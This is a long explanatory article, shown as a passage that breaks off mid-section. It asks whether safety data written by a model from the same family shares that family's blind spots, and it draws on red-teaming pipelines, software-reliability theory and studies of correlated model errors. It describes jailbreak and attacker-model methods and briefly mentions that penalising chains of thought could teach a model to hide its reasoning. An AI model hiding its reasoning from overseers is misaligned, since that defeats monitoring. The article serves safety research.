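# Correlated blind spots when one model family generates its own safety data

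## How does a model family write its own safety data?

Safety training is the late stage of building a language model in which developers teach it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers start with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A *pretraining run* is one complete pass through this process, from the starting weights (the model's adjustable numbers) to a finished base model. Developers then train the base model further on requests, good answers to them, and judgments about which of two answers is better. The part of this material that concerns harm is the safety data.

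People used to write most safety data. Language models now write much of it, often using the model being trained or a closely related one. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave. Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to produce conversations, answers and rankings of answers, all of which can be used to train later Claude models.

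Models in the same family may have the same gaps. If the model that writes the data never produces some kind of harmful request, and the model in training handles that kind badly, the data will lack the examples that would have helped most. Such a *shared blind spot* is one of two ways generated safety data can fail. The other is that a model with safety training of its own may refuse to write harmful material, or may write a mild version of it.

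### From a written principle to a training pair

The usual pipeline has five steps. First, people write a list of principles or of harm categories, such as harassment, self-harm and privacy violations. A model then writes prompts (messages a user might send) covered by the list. Next, a model answers each prompt, often several times. A model then labels the answers as harmful or harmless, or as better or worse, and the developer discards the ones that score badly. Finally, the developer trains a model, which may learn by imitating the surviving answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) or by trying out answers of its own and getting a score for each (*reinforcement learning*).

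A model can therefore fill any of four roles: prompt writer, answer writer, grader or trained model. *Generator* refers to both kinds of writer. The trained model can be a chatbot, but developers also use generated data to train safety classifiers, which flag harmful messages.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a version of this pipeline that deals with personality instead of harm. Anthropic gives Claude a trait, such as telling people the truth and not just what they hope to hear, and asks it to write messages to which the trait is relevant. In an invented example, Claude writes a message from someone who has finished a first poem and wants to know if it is ready for a magazine. With the trait in its instructions, Claude then writes different answers. One praises the poem without reservation. Another praises the central image but points out that the last two verses repeat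 each other. Claude ranks the second answer higher, and the message and the two ranked answers form a training pair. Many such pairs train a *preference model*, which learns to score answers, and those scores steer Claude's further training.

Here one model does all four jobs. Anthropic's researchers choose the traits and check closely how each one changes Claude's behaviour, but the messages, answers and rankings all come from Claude.

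### Harmful requests and who will write them

Safety data is harder to generate than poems because somebody or something has to write the harmful requests. A *safety-trained model*, which developers have trained to refuse or redirect such requests, may not write them. Developers often turn to a *helpful-only model*, which is trained to follow all requests and has no training to refuse harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to write the training data for a set of safety classifiers.

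*Red teaming* is a search, by people or models, for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse, for instance by writing the request in a simple cipher. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

### How generated data took over

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used what amounts to the first half of the pipeline to find failures, not yet to make training data. One model writes questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, turned into a chatbot by a hand-written introduction placed before the conversation. Gopher also wrote the questions, so the question writer and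 the target had identical weights. The classifier was a smaller Gopher model that the team had trained on an existing set of adversarial dialogues.

In its simplest method, "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list, "List of questions to ask someone", and sampled half a million questions. About 3.7% of these drew an offensive reply from the chatbot, which produced 18,444 failures without anyone writing questions by hand. The paper also used reinforcement learning to reward the question writer for offensive replies. The share of questions that drew one rose above 40%, but most of the questions targeted the same weak spot, and 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

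Perez and colleagues acknowledged that bias limits their method. A language model picks up biases from its training text, so it writes many questions about some topics and groups of people and few about others. Biases in the classifier can then make it miss failures that the questions do trigger. Their remedies were to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that rare topics turn up at least a few times, and to write prompts aimed at particular topics. Volume helps much less with topics that the generator almost never produces, and somebody has to think of a topic before they can aim a prompt at it.

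Perez and colleagues also compared Gopher's questions with questions from paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple method and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. They took this as a sign that people and models find different failures. The evidence is modest, because these percentages measure how the questions were worded, not which failures they exposed. Still, Gopher was a pretrained model with no training to refuse, so refusal cannot explain why its questions were so mild.

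Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) used model-written text as training data for harmlessness. Anthropic's earlier assistants had learned from human judgments about which answers were more harmful. The new method replaced those with judgments from a model applying 16 short principles.

In its first stage, a helpful-only model answers a red-team prompt, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app, criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy, and rewrites it to advise against getting into the network. The model repeats the critique and rewrite for four rounds per prompt, each with a randomly drawn principle, and a pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers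 to each prompt. A pretrained model picks the less harmful one according to a principle, and its choices are used to train the preference model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The paper's claim to use no human labels for harmful outputs is accurate, but people did write some of the red-team prompts. They wrote 42,496 while trying to bait earlier models into harmful replies. A pretrained model wrote another 140,335 after seeing a few examples. For reinforcement learning, the team added 491,142 more model-written prompts. People wrote about 23% of the red-team prompts used in the first stage and about 6% of those used in the reinforcement learning stage.

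Crowdworkers who compared the finished models judged the constitutional ones more harmless than those trained on human labels. The crowdworkers held their own conversations with the models, which is a better test than one written by the same model. But Bai and colleagues note that these conversations were similar in distribution to the training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the kinds of harm that red teamers had already tried to elicit, but little evidence about kinds that neither the crowdworkers nor the generator had thought of.

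OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, presents a method for training reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, using no safety data. This helpful-only model, called G_base, is the answer writer. It receives a prompt and the safety rules for that prompt's category, then writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the example, so that the model trained on it has to learn them instead of reading them.

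The grader is a reward model, G_RM, with access to the safety policies. It filters the examples for supervised fine-tuning and then provides the reward signal for reinforcement learning, so a harm it misses can go undetected at both stages. According to the course provider BlueDot Impact, the grader receives only the prompt and the final answer during reinforcement learning, because penalising the chain of thought could teach the model to hide its reasoning. No person labels the answers. The prompts are already sorted into safety categories, so the method can improve how a model reasons about the listed kinds of harm but does not add new ones.

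### Why developers moved away from human data

Developers turned to model-generated safety data partly to save money. Perez and colleagues pointed out that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases. Another reason was the welfare of annotators. *AART* (2023), which proposes a generated alternative, cites exposure to toxic material, fatigue, and an extra burden on people from historically marginalised communities, whose experience is especially valuable for the task.

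Human data also goes out of date. As models and their uses change, developers may have to add or relabel examples at considerable cost. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* addresses this problem by having a model grade answers against written rules. With a constitution, a developer can edit a sentence and generate the data again. Bai and colleagues also complained that human labels had taught their earlier assistant to be evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation. The researchers also anticipated models that outperform people at some tasks, where human supervision alone might not be enough.

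Developers were still automating this work in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models, on the grounds that existing red teaming did not scale. Most of the reasons for using generated data concern cost, speed and working conditions, and they would hold even if it covered fewer kinds of harm than human data does.

### What makes two models relatives

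"Model family" can mean several things, and the risk of a shared blind spot plausibly differs between them.

| Relation | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Everything except the instructions in front of them | Gopher as question writer and as chatbot |
| Same pretraining run | The base model, but not the later training | A helpful-only and a safety-trained version of one base model |
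| Same data recipe | The choice and filtering of pretraining text, but not the weights | Two sizes of one model series |
| Same developer | Usually policies, staff and some training data | Successive generations of Claude |
| One trained on the other's outputs | Habits learned from the text, possibly with no pretraining in common | Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model |

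A pair of models can be related in more than one of these ways. If a Claude model writes data for its successor, the two have the same developer and the successor also learns from the older model's outputs. Models from different companies can also be related. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models to write training answers for six other models, in a variant of OpenAI's method. Most of the seven were Qwen and Llama models that the developer DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Some of them had the same base model as the model they were teaching, although the two carried different companies' names.

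Pathmanathan and Huang's results give a reason to distinguish the relations. After training, the models still gave some unsafe answers, and in those cases their internal activations stayed closer to those of the same model before training. Apparently, a model's earlier tendencies can persist even after it is trained on data from a different model. It is less clear how far this goes, because the models were small (at most 14 billion weights) and only a small add-on to the weights was trained, which may leave more of the old behaviour in place than full retraining would. The models had also been through instruction training beforehand, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

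### Harms the generator does not come up with, and harms it will not write

In the poem example, Claude might write a hundred messages about poems and business plans and none from a patient who wants reassurance about a symptom. The instructions don't forbid that message, but because it never appears, the trained model gets no practice at it. In safety data, the omission can begin with the list of categories. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) criticises earlier methods for using categories so coarse that infrequent edge cases can drop out. A longer list of rules may not solve the problem, because *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that explicit lists push models towards matching rules and leave them vulnerable to hazardous requests that the list does not mention. It proposes letting the model generate varied safety scenarios and learn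 from those, which may well generalise better but makes coverage depend even more on the generator.

*Sanitization* is the loss or softening of harmful content because the generator was itself safety-trained. The generator may be able to describe the harm, but when asked for a realistic request from someone planning a fraud, it refuses or writes a question so vague that any model would handle it safely. Removing the refusal training should help with this, but it may not help with harms the generator would not have produced even without that training. For those, a developer might use a generator from another family, a search aimed at the trained model, or people.

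The two failures also differ in how easily a developer can spot them. An outright refusal is visible in the data, and Sharma and colleagues used a model to filter out stray refusals even though their generator was helpful-only. A softened request is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary example and carries the right label. If the generator never produced a certain kind of harm, the data contains no example of it to inspect, so the developer needs another source of harmful requests to find it.

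## Why would the generator and the trained model miss the same harms?

A kind of harm can be missing from generated safety data because the generator cannot produce examples of it, produces them too rarely, or refuses to produce them. Each cause needs a different fix.

Suppose a new payment app spreads after a developer has collected the generator's pretraining text. The generator has no information about the app, so no practical number of samples would produce a request for help with a scam that exploits how the app handles refunds. Removing the generator's refusal training would not change this. A trained model from the same pretraining run lacks the same information, and may not recognise the scam when a real user describes it.

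Generated data can miss a harm simply because the harm is rare. If each sample has probability g of containing a harm, then n independent samples all lack it with probability (1 − g)^n. With g at one in a million and n at 100,000, the harm is absent about 90% of the time. The developer would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one example. Users send far more messages than that. If they bring up the same harm once in a million messages, a billion messages contain about a thousand cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same mismatch in testing, where a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

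A developer can roughly estimate the chance that a generator's next prompt will be of a new kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews an old statistical tool for this, the Good–Turing estimate, which approximates that chance by the share of samples that occur exactly once. If someone sorts 100,000 generated prompts into kinds and 200 kinds turn up exactly once, the next prompt has about a 0.2% chance of belonging to a new kind. However, with 100,000 samples, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within about 1.6 percentage points of the true figure, at 95% confidence. The estimate also covers only what this generator would write next, so it can't reveal harms that the generator would never write.

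When a kind of harm is rare in generated data, generating more data the same way is usually the wrong fix. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the similar problem of measuring harmful answers that a model gives very rarely, and finds that repeatedly sampling from that model is infeasible at scale. It samples instead from a second, less safe model that gives such answers more often. The hard part is building a second model whose harmful behaviour matches that of the first. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a more direct fix. Its training data came from records of AI agents at work, and the agents rarely committed some kinds of violation. Red teaming added 512 unsafe records, which multiplied the share of reporting faults in the data by 7.9 and the share of faults in tracking a task's state by 3.6. These figures show that deliberate search can fill thin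 categories, but they don't measure how much safer the trained model became.

A generator that refuses to write examples of a harm may still be able to write them. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) proposes a single model that would use the same weights to refuse harmful requests in one mode and write adversarial prompts in another, which developers could switch on for red teaming.

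A gap in the data, whatever its cause, matters only where the trained model fails on the same harms the generator missed, so the size of the problem depends on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers worked on a very similar question in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at once, so engineers hoped to build very reliable systems from moderately reliable parts.

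In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have filtered out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

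Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment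 had debugged. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority-voting systems built from three of the 27 programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

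### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had by then worked out why programs written separately can still fail together. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A high θ(x) means that x is a difficult input. Now pick two programs at random, one after the other. On any one input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

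E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Assuming independence means keeping E[θ]² and dropping the variance. Since a variance is never negative, that assumption understates joint failure unless every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect in most applications.

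They illustrated the point with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. This is because one tail is weak evidence that the condition favours tails. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second program more likely to fail on it even if the programmers never communicated.

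When failures are rare, two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an invented example with four possible programs and five inputs, in which a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, the chance that two programs both fail would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.0000336. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, because nearly all the failures occur on a few rare, difficult inputs.

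Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail then becomes

E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. For example, if one coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second, and the other coin has those probabilities reversed, both land tails with probability 0.24. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warned that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But they thought it reasonable to expect that what is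 difficult for one method is never exactly what is difficult for another, so mixing methods should beat using one method twice when the versions are equally reliable.

A generator is more like a procedure for finding the trained model's faults than a second copy of that model. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the mathematics to fault-finding procedures. In that paper, θA is the probability that search procedure A overlooks a particular fault. Running the same procedure twice always leaves at least as many faults as there would be if the two runs missed faults independently, because the faults that survive the first run are mostly those the procedure is bad at finding.

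Suppose a generator misses half of all harms with probability 0.1 per run and the other half with probability 0.9. One run misses 50% of the harms on average. Two runs would both miss 25% if their misses were independent, but they actually both miss 41%. Pairing the first generator with one that has the opposite strengths would reduce this to 9%. The two generators are equally good on average, so all of the improvement comes from their different strengths. Littlewood and colleagues thought such gains were more plausible in fault finding than in writing duplicate programs. They also pointed out that a procedure can be good at finding faults but poor at improving reliability if those faults seldom cause trouble. Likewise, a generator can cover hundreds of harms but do little to improve safety if users rarely bring those harms up.

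### A thousand kinds of harm

The covariance term also applies to a generator and the model it is meant to protect. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important kinds of harm, of which the trained model mishandles 10% and the generator misses 10%. If these failures are independent, the generator misses 10% of the 100 kinds that the trained model mishandles, so the model gets no training examples for 10 kinds where it needs them.

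The correlation r between the two kinds of failure is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With both rates at 10%, the covariance is r × 0.1 × 0.9, so the share of harms that are both missed and mishandled is 0.01 + 0.09r. If we assume r = 0.8 for illustration, that share is 8.2%, or 82 kinds.

| Correlation | Kinds both missed and mishandled | Share of the mishandled kinds that the data covers |
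|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The generator covers 900 of the 1,000 kinds in every row, so a developer who checked only how much of the list the data covered would get 90% each time and couldn't tell the best case from the worst.

A generator whose misses are unrelated to the trained model's failures can be the better choice even if it covers much less overall. If a generator missed 30% of all kinds, three times as many as the first, but its misses were independent of the trained model's failures, it would leave 30 of the mishandled kinds uncovered, far fewer than the first generator's 82. A weaker generator isn't always better, though. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini make the general point that one method can be so much less reliable than another that the difference between them doesn't make up for it.

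*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of dependence in software security, where AI models from one family may write, defend and attack the same code. A flaw escapes when the builder introduces it and the checker misses it, and Ghanem uses Littlewood and Miller's formula for the chance of this. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the observed rate of escapes divided by the rate expected if the builder and checker failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail together. In the example with 82 kinds, the ratio is 8.2.

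Measuring a shared blind spot in safety data would require one collection of harms that the trained model misses and another chosen without regard to either model. Neither collection could come from the generator. If the generator misses a far larger share of the first collection than of the second, the two models share a blind spot. Ghanem describes the claim that builder, defender and attacker all fail together as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly, so the article provides a framework and a test more than it provides evidence.

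### Where the overlap comes from

Ghanem also lists what two AI roles can share, from training text to the standard they are checked against. Four of these matter most for safety data.

*Shared corpora* affect the widest range of models. Developers train on much of the same public text, so two models from rival companies can have the same thin coverage of a topic. If public text contains little about a kind of fraud common in one country, neither model learns much about it. Ghanem concludes that a difference in vendor is weak evidence that two models are independent.

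*Shared base models* can also pass on the oddities of a particular pretraining run. Eckhardt and Lee's formula is about programs written separately, whereas a helpful-only and a safety-trained version of one base model share that run, so any oddity from it can show up in both. At the extreme, two exact copies doing the same task always fail together, so their joint failure rate equals the failure rate of either one. In the example with four programs, that would raise the joint failure rate from 0.0037 to 0.0058. Related models probably lie somewhere between separately trained models and exact copies, though later training can make them less alike.

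Shared tests can make models with no common ancestry miss the same harms. Suppose a popular benchmark covers 800 of 1,000 kinds of harm, and two developers improve their models until both handle all 800. If each model still fails on 100 kinds, those must all come from the 200 that the benchmark leaves out. Even if the failures are independent within those 200, the models share 50 failures on average, compared with 10 if failures were independent across all 1,000. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

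A *shared written specification* is the hardest cause to escape, because generators from every model family inherit it. In safety work, this is the constitution, policy or list of harm categories at the start of the pipeline. If it leaves out a harm, a Claude model, a Gemini model and a Llama model will all write prompts for the categories it does contain. A grader that uses the same document has no category for the missing harm either, and human red teamers would have the same gap if they worked strictly from the list. Ghanem argues that any check compares a product with a stated requirement, so no check of the product can find a harm that the requirement omits. Only the requirement's owner can decide that the harm should have been included, and they may not notice that it is missing.

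Ghanem cites a rerun of the 1986 experiment to support this point. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents and found that the resulting programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, even across different agents and programming languages. The failures clustered at hard or ambiguous clauses. The most common mistake was a shared shortcut on a difficult clause, where programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. Only a smaller group of failures, which involved comparing angles, came from ambiguity in the specification. The rerun is therefore better evidence that models have similar misconceptions than that specifications cause the shared failures.

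Two related models may miss the same harms simply because those harms are difficult for any model. Recognising a harmful request might take specialist knowledge, or the request might look harmless until the tenth message of a conversation. The 1986 programmers worked independently and still made the same mistakes. To isolate the effect of family, a researcher would have to test related and unrelated models on the same harms and compare how much their misses overlap. Only the extra overlap between related models counts against using a relative as the generator, because the rest would remain after switching to another family.

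### Does a gap in the data leave a gap in the model?

Safety training may improve how a model handles harms that have no examples in the data, contrary to the assumption so far. A model that learns to refuse help with forged passports may also refuse help with forged diplomas, even if the data doesn't mention diplomas. Developers who train on principles are counting on this kind of generalization.

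If training generalised well enough to fix nine in ten of the missing harms, the 82 kinds in the example would shrink to about 8, and the 10 kinds under independence would shrink to 1. The overlap would still leave about eight times as many kinds unfixed, but the damage would be small, and a developer might reasonably work on something else. If generalisation were nearly perfect, the generator's family would hardly matter.

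It probably isn't safe to assume that safety training helps equally with every harm missing from its data. Refusing to help with forged passports is similar to refusing to help with forged diplomas, but a harm that the generator could not produce may have no similar example in the data, especially if the pretraining text contained little about the whole topic. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* cites earlier research that traces some successful jailbreaks to poor generalisation of safety training and others to conflicting objectives. This suggests that generalisation has limits but doesn't establish where they are. A direct test would be to remove one kind of harm from the data, train the model, and measure how it handles that harm. The model might still do better on harms that people can easily list and remove than on harms that nobody thought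 of.

A different objection is that a model may be good at writing harmful requests but bad at responding to them safely, because these are different tasks. It can therefore expose weaknesses in a model from the same family. Gopher, for instance, exposed thousands of failures in a chatbot with the same weights. More recently, OpenAI used its own attacker model, GPT-Red, to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads.

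The formula's covariance between what the generator misses and what the trained model mishandles could be low for two models with the same pretraining. It could even be negative if the trained model did worst on subjects that both models know well. The generator would then write plenty of examples on the subjects the trained model handled worst, and using a generator from the same family would do no harm.

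These successes reduce the worry but do not remove it, because a shared blind spot consists of the weaknesses that an attacker did not find. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, on images and other media, and on jailbreaks aimed at content policies, so the weaknesses it can find depend partly on the kinds of attack its developers trained it on.

The objection does change what researchers need to measure. When two models give the same wrong answers to the same questions, their failures overlap on one task, but a shared blind spot involves two tasks: the generator fails to write examples of a harm, and the trained model fails to handle it. Missing information would cause both failures, as with the unfamiliar payment app. If a model knows about a harm but has not learned to refuse it, similar wrong answers would make the danger look greater than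 it is.

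## How much do related models' failures overlap?

Researchers have compared models' wrong answers to questions with known answers, and they have attacked many models with the same jailbreaks. These studies give evidence about which kinds of relationship between two models make them fail alike, and how often unrelated models fail alike. Neither kind of study measures a shared blind spot directly, because the models only respond to prompts that someone else wrote.

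### The same wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had answers from 349 models, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option.

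A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

Sharing a developer or an architecture (network design) accounts for only a small part of this agreement. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures matched about 40% of the time. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where many architectures are secret, having the same developer added 2.2 points to a baseline of about 60%. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each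 one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

Developer and architecture are only rough guides to how closely two models are related, since two models from one company may or may not come from the same pretraining run. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also read images, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which would fit if the image-reading model was built on a related text-only one. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.9%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who relies on company names to find an unrelated generator could therefore unknowingly pick a closely related one.

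These figures leave out how often two models get the same question wrong, which is what the formulas for coincident failure describe. They also treat all wrong options as equally wrong. Two good models may both choose a nearly correct option, or both miss a question with a faulty answer key, even if they share no ancestry. Some questions do seem to mislead every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also made some of the same confident mistakes on hard science questions, but the sample had only 12 of these, too few for a statistically significant result.

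### Adjusting for accuracy

Simple agreement rates are hard to compare between models, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

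Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each picks an option according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with these accuracies, which agree when both are right or when both happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

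Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Direct descent within a company can't explain this trend, and question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of it either, because harder questions raised similarity only slightly. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training may also make rival models more alike.

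They also tested whether similarity matters when one model labels another's training data. Small models with 1 to 3 billion weights labelled examples for students with 7 to 9 billion, across 15 language tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their errors differed from the labeller's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This is some of the best available evidence that using a dissimilar labeller helps. However, the labellers were answering existing questions, so we can't infer whether they would have generated those questions themselves.

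### Programs with the same bugs

With code, researchers can return to the question from the 1986 missile experiment and check which inputs make two programs fail. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests, then counted how many further tests two programs both failed and compared that count with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

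If two programs each fail 3 tests out of 10, and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is 0.9. The researchers' score is how many standard deviations the actual number is above the expected one, so it would be 3 if both programs failed the same three tests. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Edge cases may have scored higher partly because each problem had about twice as many of them, and the score grows with the number of tests.

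Programs written by the same model failed together more than programs written by different models. To measure the effect, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and compared each group's improvement with the improvement expected if its programs failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

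In the three-program votes, each of the 12 models did better when mixed with other models than with more of its own programs. Mixing therefore helps, but more than half of the possible improvement is still missing. The choice of partner matters a lot. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five, the best of any pair. But no mixture was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, so a developer who adds a weaker model for variety can end up with a less reliable system.

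Different failures can also have the same cause. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found one problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of a single mistake. The task was to determine whether values on a grid could be connected, and many programs checked totals such as the grid's size instead of where the values were. In safety testing, two models might likewise fail on different prompts because of the same misunderstanding, and comparing individual prompts would make them look more independent than they are.

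The code and leaderboard results conflict on whether better models' failures overlap more. Stronger models had more distinctive failures in code, whereas more accurate models made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that good models may all choose the same plausible wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, while in code the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that several weaker models made. None of these studies covers the strongest current models, so it's unclear which pattern would hold for them.

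### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

If developers don't disclose how their models are related, the models' writing may offer clues. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than apart. The researchers then shuffled the characters of each answer and compressed the pairs again to remove the part of the result that came only from length and character frequencies.

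Pairs of models that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning, the correlation between writing differences and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for differences in writing were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups.

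With accuracy held fixed, differences in meaning predicted little or no reduction in shared mistakes, so two generators that write about different topics could still have similar weaknesses. But the effect of writing differences is modest, and Tieman and Markou note that the stronger models had nearly solved several of the benchmarks, so there were few errors to compare. Developers might be able to use their measure to screen candidate generators, but not to prove that two of them are independent.

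### A twin study of jailbreaks

Developers rarely release two pretraining runs on the same data, so most comparisons can't separate the effect of the run from the effect of the data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the two using DataDecide, a public collection of small models. For each of 25 data recipes, they took three base models with 1 billion weights each, pretrained separately on the same data with different random seeds. A *seed* is a number that fixes random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the data.

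Chang and colleagues produced 150 models by giving each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. They call two models built on the same base model identical twins. They compared the twins with pairs that had the same data recipe but different pretraining runs, and with pairs that had different data recipes and different pretraining runs. All the models had the same architecture and safety data.

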